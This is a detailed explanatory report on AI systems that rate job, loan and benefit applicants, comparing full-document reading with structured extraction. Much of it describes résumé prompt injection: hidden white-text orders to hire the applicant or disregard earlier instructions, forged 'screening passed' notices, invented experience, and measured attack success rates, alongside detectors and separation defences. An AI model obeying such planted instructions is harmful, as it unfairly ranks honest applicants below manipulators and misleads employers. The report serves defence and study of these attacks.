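# Should AI models that rate people read full documents or only structured extracts?

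## The choice and the parts of a rating system

Employers, lenders and public agencies now use AI models to help rate people, for example by scoring job applications, estimating whether borrowers will repay, or checking claims for food assistance. The designer of such a system has to decide whether the model that sets the rating receives the full document or a structured extract. The full document is the evidence as the person or a third party wrote it, such as a résumé, an essay, a case note or an interview transcript. A structured extract is a fixed set of fields filled in from that document, such as years of experience or a score from 0 to 4 on some criterion. Most of the direct evidence on this choice comes from hiring, and findings about résumés may not apply to loan files or benefit claims.

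Elena Marin, an invented applicant, wants a job as a logistics analyst at a hospital group. She has six years of relevant work experience, followed by a two-year gap in which she cared for her father. Her diploma is from a foreign university. She lists the programming language Python among her skills, but nothing else in her résumé shows her using it.

A model that reads the whole résumé gets all of this in her own words. It also gets much that the employer never asked for, including her name, her street address, the choir she sings in, and the slightly stiff English of her opening paragraph. A model that works from ten fields gets only the middle column below.

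| Field | Value the model receives | What the résumé contains |
|---|---|---|
| Years of relevant work | 6 | Six years planning deliveries for a medicines wholesaler, with an account of rerouting refrigerated vans during a strike |
| Last job type | Planner | "Senior delivery planner" |
| People supervised | 3 | Two sentences on how she trained three junior planners |
| Months since last job | 24 | Two years caring for her father after his stroke |
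| Highest degree | Bachelor's | A five-year diploma with no exact local equivalent |
| Field of study | Engineering | Transport engineering, with a thesis on hospital supply routes |
| Degree from this country | No | The name and city of the university |
| Python | Yes | One word in a list |
| Demand forecasting | Yes | She built the wholesaler's weekly forecast |
| Right to work | Yes | One line on her permit |

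The schema is the list of fields and the values each may take, and someone has to choose it before any document arrives. Python and forecasting are both recorded as "Yes", although Elena shows a piece of work for one and only mentions the other in a single word. Separate values for "claimed" and "demonstrated" would have kept that difference. Two years of nursing a parent and two years of failed job applications are both recorded as 24 months. The schema also leaves out the choir and the street address, and the employer may want them left out.

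### Why a language model gets everything as one text

Newer systems usually read documents with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text so far. To get Elena's résumé scored, the employer's software sends the model a prompt made up of an instruction ("score this candidate against these requirements") and the text of the résumé.

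Older software can keep data separate from instructions. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts databases with language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A programmer can put a user's input into a separate slot of a database query, and the database will never execute that input as a command. A language model has no such slot. David C explains that the model does not distinguish data from instructions internally and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark where the résumé starts and ends, or train the model to give priority to the employer's words. Both make misuse harder, but the underlying technology still does not separate data from instructions.

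This is why an applicant can insert an instruction for the model to approve her (instruction injection), or add false or padded qualifications, often invisible to a human reader, for the model to take as facts (data injection). Both terms come from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

### Five parts

A rating system has five parts, though one program may do the work of several.

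The first part of a rating system collects evidence by requesting documents from the person being rated or from a third party, such as a former employer. Later parts cannot recover evidence that was never requested.

Extraction takes the full document and the schema and produces the completed fields. The extractor may be a language model, a simpler program or a clerk, and it does more than copy. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (Lo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a résumé-screening system in which a language model extracts the position sought, self-evaluation, skills, work history, basic information and education. The paper counts the model's ability to infer missing details and recognise implied skills as a strength. An extractor like this might credit Elena with Python because people in her line of work tend to know it, which would be a judgement about her made before any rating.

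The rater, which can be a model or a person, takes the evidence, as full documents or extracts, along with the employer's criteria, and produces a score, a rank or a recommendation. Lo and colleagues' rater gives up to four points for work experience, two each for skills and education, and one each for self-evaluation and basic information. It also looks up the employer's requirements for the post, so the same résumé can score higher for an internship than for a directorship.

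Combination turns separate scores into one result. Under mechanical combination a fixed rule does this. Lo and colleagues use a weighted sum,

final score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ + w₅S₅,

where each S is one of the five sub-scores and the weights w add up to 1 and stay the same for every job. If the weights are equal, candidates rank by their plain totals. Suppose Elena gets 3 for experience, 1 for skills, 1.5 for education, 0.5 for self-evaluation and 1 for basic information. Her total is 7 out of 10, and anyone can look up where the other three points went. The alternative is holistic judgment, in which the rater forms one overall impression from all the evidence without a fixed rule. Rating and combination then happen in a single step, and there is no sum to inspect.

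During review, a person sees the rating and whatever other material the designer lets them open, then confirms or changes the decision. Lo and colleagues present it as an advantage that recruiters can follow each step without going back to the raw résumé. That saves time, but a wrong value in a field looks just like a right one, so a reviewer who never opens the résumé has little chance of catching the extractor's mistakes.

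### The range of designs

At one end, the rater reads the full document and gives a free verdict. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tests models this way. In its prompt, the model is an "impartial hiring assistant" that helps a manager decide between two candidates and must not favour one merely because that résumé comes first.

A scoring guide constrains how the model rates people without limiting what it reads. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), the model receives the whole résumé along with a role to play, written criteria and a few example résumés with their assessments, and it returns a score.

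Designers can instead give the rater fields with supporting quotations, where the extractor attaches to each value the passage it relied on. If a program then confirms that the passage is in the document, it counts as a verified quotation. Elena's Python field would arrive with its one-word quotation, so the rater could see how little supports it. A presentation from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) on AI in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, describes a similar but looser arrangement. A tool fills in a caseworker's screens from the documents a claimant submits and gives the worker easy access to the originals for checking.

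With only closed fields, the rater receives numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list, but no prose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to résumé screening. An isolated model reads each résumé and reduces it to a set format, such as years of experience and degree, or to a score, and a further step ranks the results. An ordinary program can enforce the format, for instance by rejecting any output that is not a number. Lo and colleagues' system also has an extractor, but its fields are not all closed, because it passes on self-evaluations and descriptions of past duties as text.

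Finally, the applicant can fill in a form. No model has to read her prose, because she does the extraction herself. Elena, for example, decides whether a five-year diploma is a bachelor's or a master's, and she ticks the box for Python. If the form requires proof, a person or a program still has to read that proof.

Apart from forms, all of these designs include a component that reads everything. In a closed-field design, the rater never reads Elena's sentences, but the extractor reads all of them, including any that she planted, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that such text can still cause it to overstate her experience. The choice is therefore about which component reads the text and whether it may pass on prose, a quotation, or only a number. In a stricter design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model that drafts the recruiter's summary never reads the résumés. It writes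 a sentence saying that one candidate has more years of experience than another, with blanks for the details, and a program fills the blanks with figures that isolated models took from each résumé.

### How common these systems are

Estimates of AI use in hiring vary with who is surveyed and what counts as use. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Thirty-nine percent reported AI somewhere in their HR function and 27 percent in recruiting; among the largest organisations, 60 percent had it in HR. Routine uses included résumé parsing, which is a form of extraction. A 2026 survey by Resume Genius, which makes résumé-writing tools, found much higher use: 87 percent of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members used AI in some part of recruitment, most often to screen résumés (58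 percent). A manager who pastes a résumé into a chatbot might well count in that survey but not in SHRM's, so SHRM's is the better guide to what organisations have formally adopted. Neither survey separates models that read full résumés from models that work from extracted fields.

In credit, by contrast, scoring at a small sample of European banks already sat near the closed-field end. EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of European Union banks that deploy AI of some kind at 92 percent. Far fewer use it to score borrowers. ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covers 13 banks, ten of which did. Those ten made up about 67 percent of the large banks under European Central Bank supervision that reported such use, which implies about 15 of the 110 banks that supplied data for 2024. None of the 13 used generative AI, which includes language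 models, for credit scoring; they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks relied mainly on models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions about fields such as income. Humans made the decisions, except on some small retail loans. Singh and colleagues caution against generalising from so small a sample.

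The parts of a rating system are easy to tell apart in American public benefits. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that, for food assistance, one tool scans pay stubs and other papers and enters the data, an AI case reader flags discrepancies, and eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) names Nevada and West Virginia as other states that have invested in AI to analyse food-assistance cases, in a programme with roughly 36 million recipients nationally. A 2026 survey by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found six states using AI to help implement new Medicaid work requirements, while most others were still exploring it. New Mexico, one of the six, plans to have AI help verify pay stubs, volunteer timesheets and class schedules, according to Kiowa County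 Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI* (2026). These tools check whether someone qualifies and do not rank people against each other, so findings from hiring only partly apply.

In an older Michigan case, a badly chosen field did serious harm without a language model. In 2013 the state automated its review of unemployment claims. According to Michigan Advance, the system averaged a claimant's entire income instead of looking at individual paychecks, and treated the resulting discrepancies as fraud. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraudulent and found that 93 percent involved no fraud.

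### Four tests

The same four tests apply to each design. The first is for manipulation, which means whether Elena can raise her rating through what she writes or hides in the document, without any change in what she can do.

A rating's accuracy is its validity, or how well it predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. Researchers usually give validity as a correlation, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. For Elena, the outcome would be how well she does the job after a year. Studies of AI raters often measure something easier, such as agreement with human raters. Lo and colleagues compared their system's scores with those of HR professionals and found a correlation of 0.70 on the résumés that the professionals had put in the top and bottom 20 percent, and 0.84 on the top and bottom 10 percent. Leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. Agreement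 with recruiters also shows accuracy only to the extent that the recruiters are accurate, and research on structured interviews has found that this depends a great deal on their method.

Fairness depends largely on proxies, which are details that stand in for something the rater should not use, as a postcode can for race. Elena's address or the name of her university could be a proxy. Closed fields can remove such details, but missing information is also a risk. A rater that lacks the reason she stopped working may instead rate her by the average for people with two-year gaps. Using a group's average in place of missing information about a person is called statistical discrimination.

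Accountability means that someone can explain a rating, check it and correct it on appeal, as the law in some places requires. When Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for benefit recipients, sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set people's hours of home care under Medicaid, he found that the state had used it for more than a year and a half with nobody on staff who could explain how it worked (Axios, *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

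## How an applicant's document can sway the model that reads it

Suppose Elena Marin wants a better rating than her record would earn, so she adds a line in white, one-point type at the foot of her PDF résumé. A recruiter who opens the file sees only blank space there. Screening software usually extracts the text and discards its colour, size and position, so her line comes through like the rest of the résumé. The software then combines this text with the employer's instruction in a single prompt. Developers have trained language models to comply with requests, so if Elena's line tells the model to rate her highly, it can make a higher score more likely.

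Zhang and colleagues found this instruction injection in real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company. Some applicants ordered the model to hire them. Others told it to disregard its earlier instructions, or added a false notice that the screening was over and they had passed, so that the model would continue from that result. Roughly 60 percent of the résumés with hidden orders combined more than one technique, and 28 percent only ordered the model to hire the applicant.

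Data injection adds false evidence to a document but no command. Elena might hide a list of forecasting software she has never used, or paste in the hospital group's own job requirements. A model that credits her with these is still doing the task it was given. Keyword-matching programs have the same weakness, and some applicants were already exploiting it in 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models.

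### How often applicants try it

The hireEZ study covers 196,682 résumés in two sets. One holds 83,277 from a candidate-matching product, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other holds 113,405 from several employers' applicant-tracking systems and goes back to July 2019. A detector flagged hidden text in 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent of the total, with 993 in the matching set and 1,037 in the tracking set. In 90.5 percent of the flagged résumés in the matching set and 95.7 percent of those in the tracking set, the hidden text was only data, mostly lists of skills. That leaves about 140 résumés with hidden instructions to the model, or one in 1,400 of all those studied. Zhang and colleagues found that all these instructions were in readable language, with none of the machine-optimised strings of near-gibberish that feature in academic work on prompt injection.

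In the tracking set, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell back to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits the jump but not the later decline. The share in the matching set also fell, from around 1.5 percent to about 1.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they tested neither idea. The estimated monthly number of flagged résumés in the matching product still rose because the total number of résumés grew.

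The 1 percent figure could be too low or too high. Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound because their detector may miss some hidden text. But their manual checks suggest that about one flag in seven is wrong, which would reduce the count from 2,030 to roughly 1,750. To look for misses, they inspected 100 résumés that had passed two different detectors and found no hidden text. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3 percent. In the pool of 61,151 résumés from which the sample came, a 3 percent rate would mean about 1,800 missed files, more than twice as many as the detector had flagged among the résumés in that comparison. The detector also looks only for hidden text, so it doesn't show whether a hidden skill is false or count applicants who lie in visible text.

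The study also doesn't show whether any of this worked. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to try attacks on live systems, where the attacks might have harmed other applicants.

### What one planted sentence is worth

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how adding one sentence to a résumé affects its ranking. They had a model rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job that required five years' experience. In an equal pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In a mixed pool, five had ten years and five had five. They then added a sentence to one résumé and had the model rank the pool again. The sentence was either general praise, which named no skill and gave no instruction, or a direct instruction about the ranking. They ran each set-up 100 times, shuffling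 the résumés each time, on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2.

The table shows the average number of places the altered résumé gained. Moving from eighth to second, for instance, is a gain of 6.

| Candidate with the planted sentence | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
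| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

How far a candidate can rise depends on where she starts. In an equal pool of ten, the average starting place is 5.5, so the average gain cannot exceed 4.5, and DeepSeek's figures come close to that. If the model otherwise sorts a mixed pool by experience, the stronger five start in third place on average and can gain at most 2 places, while the weaker five start in eighth on average and can gain up to 7. With DeepSeek, an order in the résumé therefore took almost any candidate to first or second place, regardless of experience. With GPT-4o-mini, praise lifted the résumé in only 7 percent of rounds in the equal pool, while an order lifted it in 60 percent.

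According to the abstract, injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. This holds for praise and for GPT-4o-mini, but not for orders given to DeepSeek, where the two groups in the mixed pool gained an average of 4.2 places, compared with 4.1 in the equal pool. With both models, weaker candidates in a mixed pool gained more from an order than candidates in an equal pool did. This is the worst case for an employer, because the applicants who benefit most are those it would otherwise have ranked last.

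The experiment used one job, one résumé template, and years of experience as the only measure of quality. Real applicants differ in many more ways, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

### Why it pays most when few people do it

Baxi and colleagues then inserted the sentence into more and more of the ten résumés. In equal pools, the résumés' gains with DeepSeek shrank steadily, and once about 80 percent of the résumés contained the sentence, hardly any of them rose.

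Much of this is arithmetic, because a ranking has only one first place. Suppose the model puts all *k* candidates with planted text above the rest. They share places 1 to *k*, which average (*k* + 1)/2. Their average place in an honest ranking was 5.5, so their average gain is

5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2.

One injector gains 4.5 places. Five injectors gain 2.5 each on average, and ten gain nothing.

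Under the same assumption, applicants would still gain by injecting text once the practice had spread. Honest candidates fall to places *k* + 1 to 10 and lose *k*/2 places on average, so when eight people inject, the other two drop an average of four places. An honest candidate who faces *k* injectors and joins them moves from an average place of (*k* + 11)/2 to (*k* + 2)/2, an improvement of 4.5 places whatever *k* is. When everybody injects, nobody ends up higher than in an honest pool, but anyone who stops drops to the bottom. A real model would not sort candidates so cleanly, and Baxi and colleagues did not measure what happened to the résumés without planted text.

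Applicants who hide text to sway the model probably gain close to the largest possible advantage today, because few others do it. If each applicant has a 1 percent chance of hiding text, as the hireEZ figures suggest, an applicant who does so in a pool of ten will be the only one about 91 percent of the time.

### More models and more attacks

Baxi and colleagues tried only two short sentences on two models. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They took real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, paired each candidate with jobs that plausibly suited them, and had models label 150 of the pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if it raised the label.

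The study tested four kinds of manipulation: a one-sentence order, hidden keywords from the job advertisement, a hidden, invented work history, and a forged notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. The table shows how often each succeeded, in percent, on five of the twelve set-ups tested.

| Model | Order | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | Forged requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
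| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 6.6 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 | 93.7 | 97.1 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 38.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 13.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 50.8 |

Nearly every attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when it was set to do minimal reasoning before answering, but far fewer did at its high setting. At minimal reasoning, it also did much worse than the older GPT-4o mini on three of the four attacks, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. An employer with thousands of résumés to screen has a reason to choose the minimal setting because it is cheaper and faster.

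Forged requirements usually worked best, but they are hard to compare with the single-sentence order because they were much longer and also included orders about how to label the candidate. Placement mattered too. In six of the twelve set-ups, attacks succeeded most often inside profile fields such as the candidate's name, current position or location. A free-text field can therefore carry an attack, just as an essay can.

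Because a higher label could still be correct, Mu and colleagues also asked three people with experience of technical hiring to judge 61 pairs. All three rejected the same 19. The models accepted 5.3 percent of these clearly unsuitable candidates without an attack and an average of 42.2 percent under attack, across all models and methods. The increase is large, although 19 pairs is a small sample.

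The models also disagreed with one another when no applicant was cheating. Three of them gave the same label to only 20.7 percent of 463 pairs. One accepted 80.3 percent of candidates and another 19.9 percent, so an honest applicant's chances depended heavily on which model the employer used.

### Finding hidden text before the model reads it

An employer can keep the full document and still remove much of the danger by checking whether the page a person sees matches the text a machine extracts. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that work this way, and hireEZ now uses both.

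The cheaper detector first applies simple rules that check for tiny type, letters almost the same colour as their background, and text that leaves almost no visible marks when the page is rendered. About 2 percent of résumés trip a rule, and a language model then classifies the suspicious passage as either attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. This detector produced the count of 2,030. It takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, and 86.1 percent of its flags are correct.

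The other detector turns each page into an image and gives it, along with the extracted text, to a model that can read both. The model lists whatever appears in the text but not in the image. Precision rises to 92.7 percent, and each résumé takes 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents to check. The detector sometimes failed on very long résumés because they exceeded the time limit.

Zhang and colleagues estimated both figures by checking flagged files by hand. Where the two detectors agreed, all 100 of the files they checked were real cases. Where only the cheaper detector raised a flag, 60 of 100 were real, and the rest included decorative lettering and fragments of watermarks. Where only the image comparison raised one, 41 of 85 were real, and the false alarms often occurred because the model had reported visible text as hidden. Rejecting people on a flag from one detector would therefore penalise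 some who had only used a decorative template. Mu and colleagues recommend stripping out invisible content and keeping both versions of the file for later checks. With that approach, an applicant whose file was wrongly flagged might lose a watermark but would not be rejected because of the flag.

General-purpose detectors for prompt injection did badly on the same material. Zhang and colleagues ran three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptArmor caught 7 percent of the cases and PromptGuard 5 percent. DataSentinel caught 87 percent, but it flagged nearly every résumé, and fewer than one in a hundred of its flags was correct. These programs read only the extracted text, and two of them look mainly for commands. Extraction removes the white colouring, so a hidden list of skills looks the same as a visible one. The test favoured the hireEZ detectors, because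 its 100 positive cases were ones that both of them had already caught, but the general detectors still missed hidden text that was there.

### Warnings and training

Other defences try to change how the model responds to planted text that reaches it. The simplest is a warning in the employer's prompt. Mu and colleagues added one rule telling the model to reject any candidate who tries to cheat. On GPT-4o mini, this cut the success rate of invented experience from 40.0 to 1.3 percent, and that of forged requirements from 97.5 to 44.2 percent. On GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, invented experience still succeeded 85.9 percent of the time with the rule in place.

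These results may overstate how well the warning works. The benchmark kept the web-page code and labels that concealed the planted passages, so a model could detect that text had been hidden. Text extracted from a PDF usually doesn't include such clues.

Mu and colleagues also trained a model to point out instructions inserted into a text instead of obeying them. They took 10,000 examples of ordinary requests with accompanying text and added an unrelated instruction at a random point in each text. The added instructions were harmless, so the model had to learn to recognize them by being out of place rather than by sounding malicious. None of the training examples came from hiring.

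| Attack success on the model used for the comparison, percent | No defence | Warning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 30.6 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 9.1 |
| Hidden keywords | 16.3 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Invented experience | 41.1 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| Forged requirements | 80.9 | 80.7 | 54.6 | 41.1 |

Training worked better than the warning when documents contained orders or forged requirements, but worse when they contained hidden keywords or invented experience. One would expect this from a method that teaches a model to spot instructions, since keywords and job histories contain few or none.

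The defences also made the model reject more honest candidates. It accepted 46.2 percent of them without a defence, 33.7 percent with the warning, 35.9 percent with training, and 26.8 percent with both. This looks like a poor trade if, as hireEZ found, only about 1 percent of applicants attempt an injection. Among 1,000 applicants, ten would try. The combined defence lowers average attack success by 26.3 percentage points, so it would stop two or three of them while rejecting about 190 honest applicants the model would otherwise have accepted. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since the human judges seldom agreed on who was suitable. Even so, an employer would need to measure this effect on its own applicants before using such a defence, whereas stripping hidden text has no comparable effect on honest applicants.

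### What the figures for newer models cover

The models in these hiring studies are old. Developers have since worked hard to prevent prompt injection, and their published figures are much better. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, runs a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks that people devised in public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker succeeds 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent with fifteen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 percent for fifteen attempts, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's document also gives 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The companies used different safeguards in their tests, so small differences between their results mean little.

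Defences that stop a fixed list of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. In Anthropic's coding tests, an attack program trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 56.9 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1, or 12.8 percent with extra filters switched on. Without the extra filters, every success came through an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks a request. Results also vary with the kind of task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while an attack on the same model operating a graphical interface succeeded on the first try 17.8 percent of the time.

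These tests cover agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, not models that rate people. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attack counts as successful when it causes serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unauthorised payment. A planted line in a résumé only needs to raise a candidate's score from 7 to 8. A filter that blocks dangerous actions would not stop this, because giving a candidate an 8 is normal behaviour for the model. Hidden instructions probably sway current models less often than they swayed GPT-4o-mini, but how much less often is unknown.

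The figures also don't cover data injection, which made up more than 90 percent of what hireEZ found. Resisting instructions in a résumé does not protect a model against it. If Elena lists forecasting software she has never opened, a model that follows only the employer's instructions will still read that she knows it, and nothing in the résumé will show otherwise.

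## What an extraction step blocks and what it lets through

Warnings and training are meant to stop a model from obeying instructions planted in a résumé. An employer can instead assume that the model reading the résumé will sometimes obey them, and not let that model make the decision.

The idea comes from work on AI assistants that read a user's e-mail and can also send messages or delete files. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting such an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and controls the tools. A quarantined model reads anything a stranger might have written. It has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may control its output. An ordinary program, the controller, carries messages between the two models.

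Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest e-mail. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as VAR1 and returns only that label. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the e-mail can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which could delete her files.

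Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Two years later he welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that fixes a flaw in the pattern by turning the user's command into a small program and checking where the data goes at each step.

A rater cannot score Elena Marin from a label for text it isn't allowed to read. But Willison made an exception for cases where the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them and then pass it on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a general method.

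### Why a number cannot carry an order

Jacob and colleagues block free text and let only four types of value pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list that the designer has written and vetted in advance. Most model providers offer a setting that forces output into such a format.

Elena's hidden line may cause the extractor to enter a 4 for forecasting where an accurate reading gives a 2, and the rater will then see the 4. But the field can't carry an instruction to ignore the other fields or put Elena first, because it holds only a number, and the employer wrote the field's name and decided what each number means.

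The extract also has very little room. If there are ten fields and each takes a value from 0 to 4, the number of possible extracts is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625,

and picking one of them conveys log₂(9,765,625) ≈ 23.2 bits of information. Plain computer text uses eight bits per character, so the whole extract has less capacity than three typed characters. Even a thrifty code with only 26 letters and a space would fit fewer than five letters. If a fixed rule adds up the ten values, only 41 totals are possible, from 0 to 40, and the employer can decide in advance what to do with each.

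This protection holds only while the fields stay small. A long list of numbers could spell out a message letter by letter, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. They set no general limit on the size of a whole number, although one with 200 digits could also hide a sentence. The attack would work only if the rater decoded the number, which seems unlikely, but limiting years of experience to between 0 and 60 has no downside for the employer. A free-text job title is a more practical danger, since Mu and colleagues found that attacks often worked best from fields such as name and current position.

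Some fields need thousands of possible values. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent has to identify files in a large codebase, so their quarantined model gives each file's number in a list the program made beforehand. A hiring system could do the same with universities, passing a number from an official register instead of a name copied from the résumé.

The method was tested on three agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

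| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, separated design | Attacks successful, ordinary design | Attacks successful, separated design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0 |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Software bug fixing | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design. For example, an attack on the calendar agent counted as successful if the agent e-mailed private details of the user's appointments to the attacker, and an attacker cannot request those details through a list of proposed time slots. Separation did not make the shopping and calendar agents less successful, because a few scores or time slots contained the information they needed. The bug fixer succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the bug reports, which people write in ordinary language.

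### Four designs for screening résumés

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare designs for ten applications, including résumé screening. They reason about how useful and secure each design is but did not test any of them.

| Design | How it works | Usefulness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw résumés | One model reads all the résumés together and answers the recruiter | Needs no human effort, but may lose accuracy beyond a few dozen résumés | Highly vulnerable |
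| Similarity search | A model turns the job requirements into search queries, and the system returns the résumés that match best | Ranks only by similarity | An applicant can raise her own rank but cannot otherwise affect her rivals' |
| One model per résumé | Isolated models fill in fixed fields or give scores, and a further step ranks the results | Ranks on any criteria the employer likes | The same as for similarity search |
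| Filled-in template | A model that sees no résumés writes a comparison with blanks, and a program fills them in | Depends on the template, which may take a lot of work | Planted text cannot change the template but can falsify the figures in it |

With raw résumés, applicants can attack each other. Elena's hidden line might tell the model to ignore anyone who has worked for a particular company, and the model would read it in the same prompt as her rivals' résumés. The other three designs prevent that, as long as no model reads the retrieved résumés together. In the third, the extractor that reads a rival's résumé never reads Elena's text, so she can change only her own fields. She can still push a rival down one place by rising past him, but she can't lower his score.

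Similarity search keeps the model from reading the résumés, but it is easy to exploit because an applicant who copies phrases from the public job advertisement will match the queries well. If the employer then asks a model to summarise the top candidates, the model will read her résumé, including any instructions in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present this summary as optional and warn that it makes the system vulnerable again.

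The third design, closed-field extraction, can end with either a plain sorting program, which has no language model to mislead, or a second model that receives only values a program has checked.

### When the wrong score is the harm

Jacob and colleagues consider it safe for the quarantined model to read hostile text because that model has no control over what the agent does. This makes sense for an assistant with access to someone's files. An attacker wants the agent to leak a calendar or install a program, and a wrong number in a field doesn't help with either.

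Suppose an accurate extract would give Elena a total of 24 out of 40 across ten fields, but her hidden line makes the extractor enter a four in each. The rater receives a total of 40 and, working as intended, puts her at the top. Every field has a permitted value, so this is one of the 9,765,625 possible extracts. Separation stops Elena from giving the rater instructions, but she can still raise her score by manipulating the extractor.

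Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent has some defence against this that a hiring system lacks. Its quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product, and the agent uses the median of those scores. The writer of a planted review can get it any score they want, but that one score will hardly move the median of twenty. The employer usually has only one résumé from Elena, so it can't use a median to limit the effect of a manipulated score.

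Jacob and colleagues do not aim to stop false inputs, and they acknowledge that an adversary could still get the quarantined model to pass on misleading values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an applicant can improve their rank with a malicious résumé, but note that the applicant could do the same by sending "a particularly good-looking resume".

For an employer, a résumé that merits ten fours is quite different from a hidden instruction that produces them. An applicant may need ten years to build a résumé that good truthfully. If she invents one, she puts false claims in writing, where an interviewer can ask about them, and she can lose the job if they are discovered later. A hidden instruction can get her the same scores without any false statement about her career.

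Separation is still worth having when the system does more than rate people. If it also books interviews or answers applicants' emails, a planted instruction could otherwise make it send Elena the other candidates' details. Closed fields prevent this, even when they cannot keep her score accurate.

### Indeed's attacks on a fixed-field extractor

Akdemir and Levy (2025), two researchers at the job site Indeed, found instructions to AI systems in real résumés on the site, all in tiny white type. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, they then tested how easily a hidden line can corrupt an extractor whose output format is fixed.

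Their extractor receives a résumé, a job description and the employer's criteria, about ten per job. It must rate the strength of the evidence for each criterion as a whole number from 0 to 4, where 0 means that nothing in the résumé proves or implies that the person meets it. A format setting guarantees that the output has the right structure. The output is very close to the ten-field extract above.

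The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 model draft ten messages to plant in résumés, then reviewed and edited them. They inserted one message at a time, repeated three times under the heading "Evaluation Instructions", between the work experience and education sections. They tested every combination of the ten messages, five OpenAI models, twelve ways of building the prompt and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments. Each experiment used the same 50 applicant-job pairs, with 485 criteria in all. An attack succeeded if it reduced the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount.

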